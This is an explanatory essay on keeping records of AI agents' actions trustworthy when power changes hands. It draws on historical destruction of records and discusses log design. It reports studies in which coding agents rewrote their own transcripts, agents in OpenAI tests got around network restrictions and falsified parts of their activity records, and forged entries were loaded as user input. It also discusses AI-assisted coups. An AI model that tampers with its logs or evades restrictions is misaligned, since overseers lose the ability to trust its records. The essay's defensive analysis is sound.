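# Keeping records of AI agents' actions trustworthy when power changes hands

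## Who can erase the record of what an AI agent did

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Governments and companies have begun to give agents work that officials and clerks used to do, and the record of what an agent did is usually stored on machines owned by whoever ordered the work. Keeping that record is a bookkeeping matter under stable leadership, but it becomes harder after a hostile change of leadership, meaning a transfer of control in which the outgoing or incoming side has reason to destroy, hide or falsify records. The aim is then to ensure that a successor (whoever lawfully takes over the power to investigate) can still establish who did what.

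Most of the methods are old. Archivists have long experience of what governments do to their files when they leave power, and computer scientists have known for decades how to build logs that reveal alterations. The new elements are the agents themselves and how few people may have seen them at work.

### Agents, harnesses and operators

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a short one from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any program the model can call, such as a file editor or a payment system. When a request arrives, software around the model combines it with standing instructions and any saved notes into one text and sends that text to the model. The model returns more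 text, which may contain a tool call, such as one to look up a bank account. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the software reaches a limit on steps. By then the text typically holds the user's messages, the tool calls, their results and the intermediate reasoning.

That surrounding software, called the harness, runs the agent, passes its tool calls to the outside world and normally writes its log. The operator is the ministry, company or other body that runs the agent and controls its machines. The model provider is the company whose AI model the agent calls. If the provider is not also the operator, every round of the loop sends a copy of the growing text to an outsider. A record is any stored account of the run: the instructions, the tool calls and results, the times,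 and any approvals by people.

In an invented example, a ministry runs agents that look for suspicious payments and can order banks to freeze accounts. The harness runs on the ministry's servers, and the model comes from an outside provider. The agents freeze 400 bank accounts. Six months later a rival government takes office, after the old one has had two weeks to clean up its records. The new ministers want to know who gave the instruction, what the agents had found about each account holder, and whether anyone approved the orders.

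### Where the log sits and who can delete it

In an ordinary operating system, the kernel (the protected core) writes the audit trail, and the programs it monitors cannot change it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found no such separation in AI agents. An agent's transcript sits in files that the agent's own tools can edit. In experiments on three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), two rewrote their own transcripts when running in a mode that bypasses permission checks. When resuming a saved session, all three loaded a forged entry as if the user had typed it. The experiments covered one model and particular product versions, and they tested whether a barrier exists, not how often an attack gets past it. Even so, the lack of a barrier is enough to weaken a transcript's value as evidence.

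*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, requires the harness to keep an append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones, in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. This is sound advice for guarding against a misbehaving agent, but it does little against a misbehaving ministry, because the ministry, as operator, still owns the separate store and its administrators hold the passwords. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has the same gap. Its guidance on auditability makes "deployers", meaning the operators, responsible for protecting logs, which works only as long as the operator wants an accurate record to survive.

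Sometimes the supplier also has a copy of the record. Three large suppliers publish what they keep by default. Anthropic does so in *API and data retention* and *Data usage*, and OpenAI in its developer documentation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers Bedrock, its service for reselling access to models, in *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

| Copy | How long it lasts by default | Who can get rid of it |
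|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcripts, in plaintext on the user's machine (Anthropic) | 30 days, adjustable | Anyone who controls the machine |
| Bedrock's log of model calls, in the operator's cloud account (AWS) | No copy exists, since logging is off by default | The operator |
| Ordinary calls to Claude models (Anthropic) | No conversation content; 30 days for a listed group that includes Claude Fable 5.2 | The provider, on schedule |
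| Sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts (Anthropic) | Until the customer deletes them | The operator |
| Abuse-monitoring logs (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days | The provider, on schedule; approved customers can keep their content out |
| Saved state of hosted agents (OpenAI) | Until the customer deletes it | The operator |

The operator can delete most of the long-lasting copies, and most copies it can't delete expire within a month. In the invented case, the successor arrives after six months, so the provider's routine copy of that night would have expired automatically about five months earlier.

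Exceptions include sessions flagged by Anthropic's automated safety systems, which the company may keep for up to two years, and anything the law requires either company to keep. Anthropic also has a compliance service for organisations that stores transcripts from users' machines for six years by default. That would be long enough, but the organisation can set its own period. Administrators of an OpenAI enterprise workspace can also decide how long its content is kept, and OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. If a ministry deleted its records on the first day of the two weeks before the handover, any remaining copy would therefore last at most sixteen days after it. To preserve that copy, the successor would need to know whom to ask and have a legal order ready almost immediately.

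When an operator turns on Bedrock's logging, the log can capture the full request and response, and each entry automatically includes the caller's identity. But Bedrock delivers the log only to the operator's own account.

### Destroying, rewriting, or never writing

Outgoing leaders may destroy records before they leave office. Péter Magyar's party won Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026, ending Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power. The next day, Magyar accused the outgoing foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, of shredding files about sanctions (Zsiros, *Péter Magyar accuses outgoing foreign minister of destroying confidential documents*, 2026). By that Friday he was citing reports that officials were destroying sensitive documents, and his party had opened an online platform for anonymous tips (Reuters, *Hungary’s Magyar says documents from outgoing government being destroyed*,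 2026). In June the new foreign minister, Anita Orbán, told the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* that the ministry had shredded many documents after the election (covered in the Hungarian daily Népszava, *Orbán Anita*, 2026). All of these accusations come from the winning side, and any files that were shredded can no longer be checked. If a ministry used AI agents, its administrators could delete the transcripts, close the cloud account and shorten the retention period in an afternoon.

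The people who take power may also have reasons to tamper with the record. A new minister may want to keep using the agents that froze the accounts, and not want anyone to look closely at how they work. Or the minister may want to make the predecessor look worse than the facts justify, and add an instruction to the record that nobody gave. This is easy to do in plain text files. The forged entries that Li and colleagues planted only had to follow the transcript's format, and the transcripts took their timestamps from the machine's own clock, which an administrator can set.

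A deliberate purge of records can also look like routine maintenance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and communicated through a message board. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the service the agents had been using. The paper describes this as a clean-up and does not allege concealment. A ministry's new technical staff could wipe an inherited system in the same way, perhaps in good faith, and an investigator would struggle to tell whether they had meant to destroy evidence.

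This threat also harms honest successors. If the new government could have altered the logs, the former minister can dismiss a genuine entry as a fabrication, and the new government has no good way to prove otherwise.

The remaining option is to prevent the record from being written. In August 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) wrote to the US Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, and to the National Archives, demanding that the department stop shredding documents and using disappearing messages. These, too, are allegations. An operator can get a similar effect with an AI agent by leaving the cloud log off, obtaining a zero-retention agreement from the provider where the model allows one, and having the harness clear its transcripts early. Whether this counts as destroying a record is a subtle legal question, since most of the record never existed.

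Outsiders may not even know that there was an agent. US agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) points out that the requirement exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence community and national-security uses. It adds that relying on usage logs often means having insider access or taking the government's word. Atkinson and O'Bryan instead ran a detector of AI-written text over about 3,000 public documents from ten US and Chinese sources. Four of the ten showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing by 2026, against almost none in 2021. Because the method only examines published text, it can detect that a ministry drafts press releases with a chatbot, but not that it uses an agent to freeze accounts.

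### Fewer witnesses

If officials had frozen the 400 accounts by hand, several people would have had to draw up the list, look into the account holders and send the orders, and a lawyer might have asked about the legal basis. Any of them could have refused, kept a copy, called a journalist or testified afterwards. Magyar's platform for tips depended on such people. With agents, one official can type an instruction, and the only detailed record of what the agents did is the harness's log.

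An AI agent's harness can log every lookup and every order, which no office full of clerks has ever done, so agents could in principle make government easier to investigate than it was before. But all of that detail may sit in one place under one administrator's control, and deleting a file is easier than silencing thirty clerks.

Agents also make it harder to tell whose instruction was in force. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a running agent does not stop following an order just because the official who gave it has left office. If the ministry's agents freeze another account in the new government's first week, the old minister's order and the new minister's inaction both contributed, and nobody can separate the two without a dated record of instructions.

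In the extreme case, the argument about witnesses applies to seizures of power. Anyone who takes over a state against its rules has so far needed many helpers, such as soldiers, police, clerks and engineers, who can refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do most of that work and followed the instructions of whoever controlled them, a small group might need only a few conspirators, and far fewer people could raise the alarm. Nobody has observed this scenario. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related path in which an AI company uses its most advanced systems only internally, power accumulates there without anyone outside detecting it, and democratic institutions give way gradually or abruptly.

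For a coup to succeed, the conspirators have to meet several conditions. The AI systems have to obey, although a developer can train a model to refuse. The group has to manage without the people who run banks, barracks and data centres, or keep them from finding out. And the activity has to stay hidden for long enough. Trustworthy records mainly affect the last condition, but they matter even if a coup never comes close to happening, because a government can freeze 400 accounts for bad reasons without one.

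### Four requirements

A record that is to survive a hostile change of leadership has to meet four requirements.

Completeness means that every relevant action was recorded in the first place. If 400 accounts were frozen but the ministry's log lists only 390, ten account holders have no record to point to, and protecting the log later won't help them. The harness may have failed to log those ten freezes, which is one reason to want a second recorder outside the harness's control.

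Integrity means that nobody has altered, removed or reordered entries since the recorder wrote them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, names audit-trail integrity as a gap and calls for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. Like the separate store, such logs are meant to prevent tampering by the agent, but a successor also has to worry about tampering by the agent's owner.

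Availability means that the content still exists and the successor can obtain it. Even a flawless log is unavailable if the old government burned the disk it was stored on, and so is a provider's copy that was deleted after 30 days.

Finally, the right people must be able to read the record, and preferably nobody else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may contain the full task, intermediate reasoning and personal data, which makes it a high-value target. The ministry's log would hold the finances of 400 people, many of whom may have done nothing wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for an agent's actions to stay reconstructible "by authorised parties", but it is unclear who that means when two governments each claim to be the authorised party.

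Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet. Keeping more copies improves availability but gives thieves more chances to steal the record. Encryption keeps out unauthorized readers, but if somebody loses or destroys the key, nobody can read the record. Measures that protect integrity don't make a record complete. Sealing the list of 390 freezes would protect it from changes but wouldn't add what was left out.

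### Hashes, signatures and encryption

Three cryptographic tools recur in nearly every proposal for meeting these requirements.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns an input of any length into 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3, and the remaining characters look just as unrelated. If somebody changes "freeze account 117" to "freeze account 171" in the ministry's log, the new fingerprint will not match the old one. The old fingerprint has to be stored where the editor cannot reach it, because anyone can compute a new hash for an altered file. Hashing is also a poor way to keep content secret, since anyone who guesses the content can confirm the guess by hashing it.

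A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret number, the private key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a log entry whose hash is 2, the holder raises 2 to the seventh power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 29 to the third power and dividing by 33, which leaves 2 again. If somebody changes the entry so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 2, and the mismatch exposes the change. Real keys have 600 digits or more, so that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A valid signature proves only that someone used the private key, not who used it or whether the signed statement is true, so an outgoing ministry that still holds its key can put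 a valid signature on a false log.

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. The simplest cipher shifts each letter along the alphabet. With a key of three, FREEZE becomes IUHHCH, and anyone who knows the key can shift it back. Someone without the key could find it in at most 25 attempts, but modern ciphers allow so many keys that trying them all is impractical. The ministry could therefore give an outside archive an encrypted copy of its log without showing the archivists anybody's bank balance. But if the only key disappears during the two weeks of cleaning up, no one will be able to read the archive's copy, even if it is intact.

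Hashes and signatures can reveal tampering with a record, but they can't restore the original entries. Suppose the old government deletes 50 of the 400 entries and the successor has the original hash from an outside source. The successor can show that the log has changed, but it would need another copy of the entries to find out which 50 accounts are missing and who ordered the freezes.

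## How governments have destroyed records and how some survived

Governments destroyed awkward files long before AI agents existed, and in a few cases investigators later worked out who gave the orders and which records survived. The fullest account comes from South Africa, where the law that set up an official inquiry also required it to find out what had gone missing. East Germany's secret police had much less time to destroy their files, and members of the public physically intervened. Four shorter cases come from Britain, the United States and Guatemala.

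### South Africa

Apartheid South Africa documented almost everything it did to its citizens, from racial classification to surveillance. In February 1990 the white-minority government lifted its ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, and began negotiating a transition to democracy. The new government took office in May 1994, so the old one had four years to go through its files. The *TRC Final Report*, the 1998 report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the new democracy's inquiry into apartheid-era abuses, has a long chapter on what officials did with the files in those years.

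The Archives Act of 1962 made it a crime to destroy a public record without permission, which from 1979 had to come from the Director of Archives. But the Act had a loophole, according to Harris (2000) in *They should have destroyed more*. It exempted documents that "from their nature" called for some other treatment, and nobody had settled which documents those were. Verne Harris worked as an archivist in the State Archives Service at the time.

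In 1978 the Prime Minister signed guidelines that let heads of department destroy classified records. The guidelines did not mention the Act. The archives service, whose own standing instruction was to treat every classified file as provisionally worth keeping, learned of them only in 1991, because the National Intelligence Service, the civilian spy agency, had destroyed a recording of a meeting between President P. W. Botha and Nelson Mandela, who was then in prison. The archivists objected. In December 1991, thirteen years after the guidelines were signed, government lawyers provided a legal justification in two opinions, which held that "sensitive" documents were by their nature not archives.

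By then the intelligence service had already started destroying its records. In October 1991 its managers told staff to destroy paper records unless there were very good reasons to keep them. Staff were to keep anything still relevant to security on microfilm or in electronic form, because it was safest there and easiest to erase quickly. They also had to remove references to the most sensitive covert operations from the electronic index. The destruction peaked in 1993. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission established that headquarters alone destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm in six to eight months that year, partly in a furnace belonging to the steelmaker Iscor. The agency's rules required destruction certificates, but staff seldom prepared them. The destruction continued until late 1994, months after the change of government, and in that last phase officials destroyed most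 of the administrative records for 1989 to 1994.

The political police, the Security Branch, left even less of a trail. In March 1992 its head office ordered the destruction of all operational records, including papers the police had confiscated from activists. The order also covered any documentation of those records. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission never found out who had issued the order or exactly what it said, because local offices had apparently received it by word of mouth. Some offices destroyed their records at the plants of private paper and packaging companies.

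The Cabinet joined in on 2 June 1993, when it approved guidelines that let heads of department destroy "state sensitive" records. A month later the Security Secretariat, which served the council that ran security policy, sent a circular advising all departments to destroy classified papers they had received from elsewhere. Harris heard about the circular from contacts in other departments and told the Director of Archives. When nothing had happened after a week, Harris leaked it to the ANC, the press and Brian Currin, a human rights lawyer. Currin went to court, while the government insisted that departments were only clearing out duplicates. In September the two sides settled and agreed that classifying a record did not by itself exempt it from the Archives Act.

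The settlement changed little. Neither Currin nor the archivists knew about the Cabinet's June guidelines, and departments continued to destroy records. In November another government legal opinion reaffirmed the old loophole without mentioning the settlement. Currin later told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that enforcing the agreement would have meant tying the government's hands and confiscating its machinery. The archives service was too junior to enforce it, and its leadership didn't try very hard. In 1992 the foreign ministry asked for permission to destroy certain "special projects" files. When the Director of Archives told it to hand them over, the ministry withdrew the request and said the files were only empty covers. The Director refused to let his staff investigate.

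Some officials saw a risk in destroying too much. In an internal paper that the Truth and Reconciliation Commission reprinted, they reasoned that gaps would arouse suspicions worse than anything in the missing documents. They also assumed that people had already taken private copies, and noted that the government would need an original to expose a falsified one. An outgoing government can therefore also benefit from records that nobody can forge, though in this case the reasoning stopped few officials from destroying records.

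The paper recommended keeping the signed Cabinet minutes, and they survived. President F. W. de Klerk's office had first asked the government's chief legal adviser whether the outgoing ministers could take such papers with them. One reason, according to a draft memorandum, was to "keep this information out of the hands of future co-governors". The adviser said they could not. Harris suspects that the Cabinet then did not destroy the minutes because the press and the new government would have looked for them at once, and because ministers could not have blamed their loss on junior officials misreading a guideline.

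Elsewhere, records survived because people overlooked them or disobeyed orders. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported that investigators found certain operational records intact at eleven police offices. They also found eleven backup tapes of the Security Branch's computer database, seven of which were still readable. Three offices had kept lists of the files they sent away for destruction, although the order forbade such lists. The prison service kept its case files on every political prisoner, and a directorate in the justice ministry ignored the 1993 guidelines. Military Intelligence left behind many boxes, which prompted an army lawyer's remark to Harris that became the title of his article.

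Other files survived because officials had stolen them. Operatives apparently took documents home as "insurance policies", in the words of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. In 1997 intelligence officers came across several trunks of classified papers about South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme. The programme's former head, Brigadier Wouter Basson, had stored them at a former colleague's premises.

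The destruction continued after apartheid ended. In 1995 the new government merged the old intelligence services with those of the liberation movements to form two agencies. One of them, the National Intelligence Agency, inherited files from the "homelands", the nominally self-governing territories that apartheid had set aside for Black South Africans. An agency committee reviewed some of these files and, by its members' estimate, marked about 5 per cent for preservation. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's inspectors thought the true share was far smaller. The agency destroyed the rest, the last batch in November 1996. By then, destroying intelligence documents had been banned since June 1995, and a Cabinet ban had covered all state records since November 1995.

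It is unclear how far this was a purge by the new rulers, since the merged agency included the old services, and Harris reads the episode as old habits persisting. But Harris saw files that could have caused serious trouble for people on the winning side who had since become prominent, and a colleague on the inquiry wondered aloud whether it would have been better if everything had been destroyed.

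The commission found the Cabinet, the State Security Council, the old intelligence service and the Security Police culpable, along with the officials of the new agency who had carried on. Soggot (1998) reported in *Apartheid's dirty secrets went up in smoke*, a newspaper article on the findings, that the commission held the head of state of the time responsible for the destruction after 1990. It also faulted the liberation movements for not using their leverage. An ANC commission had proposed banning the destruction of records in March 1992, but the party's leaders never raised the ban in the negotiations. None of these findings was a conviction, and from 1990 to 1994 the archives service never used the Archives Act to open a criminal investigation. The fine on conviction was only 200 rand.

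The evidence for the South African account has weaknesses. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission examined only "hot spots" that had already attracted allegations, and its teams had to rely on guides appointed by the bodies they were investigating. Harris leaked the circular, served on the investigating teams and drafted parts of the report, so his article does not independently confirm the report. He adds that in 1999 a Security Police file turned up at an office that had reported destroying all such files. The broad outline seems solid, particularly the Cabinet's role, which is documented in its own guidelines, but the totals are much less certain.

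### East Germany

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the secret police known as the Stasi, had only weeks to destroy its records. By early November 1989 mass demonstrations were getting closer to its local offices, and on 6 November the minister, Erich Mielke, issued an order about "reducing the stock" of internal regulations. According to the commentary in Stasi Mediathek's *Weisung des Ministers zur Aktenreduzierung in den Kreis- und Objektdienststellen*, from the Stasi archive's online collection, local offices were to destroy most of their regulations on the spot and to move files on informants and victims to regional headquarters, depending on the danger. Many offices confused the two tasks and destroyed the personal files as well.

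Stasi staff burned, pulped and shredded documents, or tore them up by hand and stuffed the pieces into bags for later disposal. Nobody has been able to work out how much they destroyed in total. In a note of 13 December 1989, quoted in the Bundesarchiv's *Stasi raus*, the passport control department listed about 173 tons already destroyed at paper mills and another 37 tons waiting.

On the morning of 4 December a Stasi officer confirmed on Berlin radio that the Stasi was destroying files. In Erfurt a group of women went to the public prosecutor and then forced their way into the regional Stasi office. People occupied the offices in Suhl, Rostock and Leipzig the same day, and the occupations spread across the country over the following days. Usually a prosecutor arrived with the police and sealed the cupboards and archive rooms, and citizens then stood guard. This slowed the destruction but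 did not end it. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, notes that the joint arrangements with police and prosecutors also gave people chances to hide their responsibility and destroy more files. Demonstrators did not occupy the Berlin headquarters until 15 January 1990, which left its staff six more weeks with the files.

The next attempt to destroy records came from a government that presented itself as a break with the past. On 7 December the new prime minister, Hans Modrow, and a state secretary, Walter Halbritter, told their delegates in the regions to have documents destroyed. Their justification, set out in Stasi Mediathek's *Schreiben von Modrow und Staatsekretär Halbritter an die Beauftragten des Ministerrates*, sounded like a concern for privacy. The Stasi had no right to gather the information, they argued, so the state should get rid of it at once, under official supervision.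 Civic groups and some of the delegates protested. The next day, according to Stasi Mediathek's *Anweisung von Staatssekretär Halbritter an die "Beauftragten des Ministerrats*, Halbritter withdrew the instruction and replaced it with one to secure the material and archive it where necessary.

In the first half of 1990, the old parties and the opposition negotiated the transition at the Round Table. Together with the interim government, the Round Table approved further destruction, including that of the foreign intelligence service's records. Bundesarchiv's *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents* mentions resistance and pressure around these decisions, but says that destroying the card indexes of travellers who had entered and left the country was in keeping with normal data protection rules. Privacy was therefore sometimes a valid reason to destroy records, which is one reason it is also an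 effective pretext.

A microfilm copy of the foreign service's central card index survived outside the country, where the people shredding the originals in Berlin could not destroy it. It turned up in Virginia at the headquarters of the CIA, the American foreign intelligence agency, and Baltic Worlds reports that German counterintelligence officers were allowed to take notes from it in 1993.

Far more Stasi records survived in Germany itself, including about 111 kilometres of shelved paper and some 16,000 bags of torn documents. Archivists began piecing the torn documents together by hand in the 1990s. By January 2026 they had wholly or partly restored about 1.74 million sheets from roughly 600 bags, according to the German federal government's *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026). At that pace, restoring the remaining bags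 would take more than seven centuries.

To speed this up, the research institute Fraunhofer IPK wrote software that matched scanned scraps, and in 2013 it showed that the method worked in principle. But the scanners could not cope with the volume, and the software never reached the planned 80 per cent automation. The project restored about 91,000 pages from 23 bags, cost around 6.5 million euros and stopped in 2016. The archive has since proposed a new pilot for three million euros, but there is currently no money for it. Paper that the Stasi had put through a shredder could not be restored, and in 1991 the new records office inspected a few thousand bags of it and threw them out.

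Responsibility for the destruction is difficult to assign to individuals other than Mielke. His successor, Wolfgang Schwanitz, sent contradictory telegrams minutes apart, telling local offices to stop destroying files, to push the occupiers back and to cooperate with them. The restored pages have been more useful for establishing what the Stasi had done before the destruction. They have confirmed who worked as an informant and helped victims clear their names.

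### Britain, the United States and Guatemala

As Britain's colonies approached independence, officials separated the files that the new governments could inherit from those to be kept from them. In 1961 the Colonial Secretary, Iain Macleod, instructed colonial administrations not to hand over papers that might embarrass the British government or expose informers. Officials burned some of the withheld files, sank others at sea in weighted crates and shipped the rest to Britain, which treated them as its own property. Kenya asked for its papers back more than once, without success.

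The shipped files came to light through a lawsuit. In 2009 a group of elderly Kenyans sued the British government over torture during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. Historians helping them had found references to boxes of files leaving Kenya just before independence, and in 2011 the Foreign Office admitted that it held about 8,800 files from 37 former colonies at a secure site in Buckinghamshire. In 2013 the government expressed regret and paid about £20 million to more than 5,000 claimants in a settlement that covered the torture but not the burning of records.

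In the Iran-Contra affair, US investigators used routine backup tapes to recover many of the e-mails that White House officials had deleted. Officials in Ronald Reagan's White House had secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. When the story began to come out in November 1986, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, and his aide Oliver North deleted more than 5,000 e-mails, and North also shredded papers. North told Congress he had believed that a deleted message was gone. A jury convicted him of destroying documents, among other charges, but an appeals court set the verdict aside because his testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced witnesses. The White House planned to wipe the tapes in January 1989 as part of the changeover between presidents, but a private research group, the National Security Archive,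 obtained a court order to stop it the day before Reagan left office.

In 2002 the CIA filmed the interrogation of two terrorism suspects at a secret prison in Thailand, including sessions of waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's clandestine service, had all 92 tapes destroyed after agency lawyers told him he had the authority. The public learned of this two years later, and in 2010 a special prosecutor closed the inquiry into the destruction without bringing charges. No copies of the tapes have emerged, but cables from the prison survived, as did the notes of the agency's inspector general, whose staff had watched the recordings in 2003. Senate investigators used the cables and other internal documents to reconstruct much of what had happened, but nobody can now check the written accounts against the footage.

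Guatemala's police kept their archive, but when a truth commission investigating the civil war of 1960 to 1996 asked the government for police files, officials said there were none. In July 2005 staff of the human rights ombudsman went to inspect explosives stored at a police compound in Guatemala City and found about 80 million pages, many of them in damp heaps on the floor. The archive seems to have survived mostly because nobody bothered with it. In 2010 a court used documents from it in sentencing two former policemen to 40 years each for the 1984 disappearance of Edgar Fernando García, a student and trade unionist.

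### What the cases have in common

Most of the destruction had a rule or a legal opinion behind it, which makes motive hard to prove. All archives discard most records. South Africa's archivists estimated that their official policies preserved about 15 per cent of state records, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission cites other countries that keep as little as 1 per cent. The amount destroyed is therefore not evidence of a cover-up. The South African intelligence service revealed its motive in its 1992 guidance, which listed improving the image of the government and the service among the aims. If a ministry's agent transcripts had expired, a successor would similarly need to know who set the retention period, when, and whether anyone shortened it just before an election.

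The useful records that survived were usually copies or summaries that the people ordering the destruction had forgotten or could not reach, such as the police backup tapes, the White House backups and the microfilm at the CIA. Computer systems produce stray copies all the time, which is somewhat encouraging. But four of the eleven South African tapes had become unreadable, and the intelligence service had chosen electronic storage partly because it was quick to erase. A police force with dozens of regional offices also has many more places where a copy might be overlooked than a ministry that keeps one log in one cloud account. It is wiser to arrange for an extra copy in advance than to rely on one surviving by luck.

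A list of files can show later which ones are missing. The head of South Africa's Security Secretariat swore in an affidavit that the intelligence service had kept a full set of the State Security Council's records. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported that the set that reached the archives in 1995 had large gaps, which a former official blamed on routine destruction in the 1980s. If someone else had held a complete list from before the purge, archivists could have checked the claim item by item. The Security Branch evidently understood this, since its destruction order covered the paperwork about the files as well as the files. A list is also much smaller than the records it describes and can reveal far less about the people in them, so an outside body could hold one even if it could not be trusted with the records.

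South African officials took more than half a year to burn 44 tons of paper. That was long enough for an archivist to hear about the wider purge and for a lawyer to go to court, though neither could stop it. In Erfurt, people could see that something was happening and intervene. Agent logs could probably be deleted before a crowd reached the data centre, so their protections have to be working before a change of leadership is in sight.

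Records also need protection from the next government. Modrow's instruction, the Round Table's decisions and the new South African agency's disposals all came after the old leadership had fallen or begun to share power. The motives seem to have been mixed and to have included some real concern for privacy, but the effect on the people whose files were destroyed was the same whatever the motive.

All of these lessons come from purges that at least partly failed, because a completely destroyed archive leaves no case to study. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission asked how it could establish that a record had ever existed once someone had destroyed it together with every document that pointed to it. Nobody can therefore tell from these six cases how often purges succeed, and the cases probably make survival look more common than it is.

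From 1986 to 1991, South Africa's National Intelligence Service secretly ran and paid for an intelligence service in the KwaZulu homeland. As far as the investigators could determine, none of the KwaZulu service's records survived. They could describe it only because former operatives agreed to talk.

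## Recording what the agent did, and who writes the record

In KwaZulu, investigators could at least talk to the operatives. An AI model normally keeps no memory of a run after it ends, so if the new ministers asked it why it froze an account six months ago, its answer would be a guess. A successor can learn about the run only from entries that a person or a program wrote at the time.

### What one entry should contain

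Suppose an agent orders a bank to freeze account 117. The log entry should name the tool the agent used and give the exact arguments, here the bank, the account number and the stated reason. A summary such as "froze a suspicious account" would not help a customer whose account the agent froze because it confused 117 with 171. The entry should also record the effect, here the bank's reply, because orders can fail or time out and the order alone doesn't show whether the account was frozen.

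Each log entry should include the full instruction and the person responsible for it. Agents often work from standing instructions that the harness loads each time they start. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision, including standing instructions, to be recorded with a named person before anyone acts on it. The record would also show who objected beforehand and what they said. In practice, a log can usually capture only the login used to enter the instruction. Officials share logins and ministers ask assistants to type for them, so there may be several people between the one named in the log and the one who decided.

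The entry for an approval should show what the approver had on the screen, as well as who approved and when. An official who clicked once to approve a list of 400 accounts did something quite different from one who opened 400 files.

Investigators also need to know which versions of the model, instructions and tools the agent was using. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) points out in *NovaFabric* that an agent has many parts that change independently, any of which could have caused a bad result. If the ministry's agents suddenly began freezing charities' accounts, the cause could be a new order, a new model or a changed database, and the dates of those changes may be the only way to tell which. Running the agent again would not show the cause, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

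Finally, agents hand work to other agents. If a coordinating agent splits the list of 400 among four others, each of their logs begins with an instruction from software. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore calls for records that link the original intent to the delegation, the authorisation and the execution. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes "attribution laundering", in which an adversary could hide behind a crowd of agents. If several interchangeable agents share a harmful act, and any of them would have stepped in had another dropped out, no single agent looks decisive.

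Capturing all of this is hard even for someone who wants to. In tests, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's experimental recorder logged every model call and tool call it should have. But across ten scenarios it captured only about 65 per cent of the evidence each scenario was supposed to produce, because it does not yet cover some kinds of event.

### Reasoning and actions

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text is weaker evidence than the record of their actions. If the log shows that the agent froze account 117, the bank can check that, but no outsider can confirm a stated reason. Even a perfect copy of the reasoning proves only that the model produced those words. Sardianos and colleagues cite research in which the reasons that models gave did not match what had determined their behaviour. They add that the problem gets worse when developers optimise a model against a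 monitor. Their proposed design keeps the reasoning on file but never treats it as evidence of what caused an action.

The reasoning is still worth keeping, because it can help an investigator decide where to look. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, published by the AI evaluation group METR, notes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs. But agents may also tamper with the evidence. During a July 2026 incident that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms, agents in the company's internal tests falsified parts of their own activity records. The falsifications were all small in scale and appeared in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Rein concludes that developers should treat an agent's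 transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input and protect the systems that record them as carefully as any other critical security system.

### A draft standard for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. It has no official standing so far. The August 2026 revision meets some of an investigator's needs much better than others.

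| What an investigator needs | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| The action with its exact arguments | The tool's name and a hash of the arguments; the log must not contain raw inputs or outputs |
| The instruction and the person behind it | An optional hash of the input; no field for the person who gave the instruction |
| The approval | A record when the agent refers a matter to a human; an optional note when a human intervenes, preferably under a pseudonym or role |
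| The effect | A mandatory outcome, such as success, failure or timeout, and a hash of the tool's response |
| Versions | The agent's version is mandatory; those of the model and the tools are optional |
| Delegation | The receiving agent's identity and a hash of the task |

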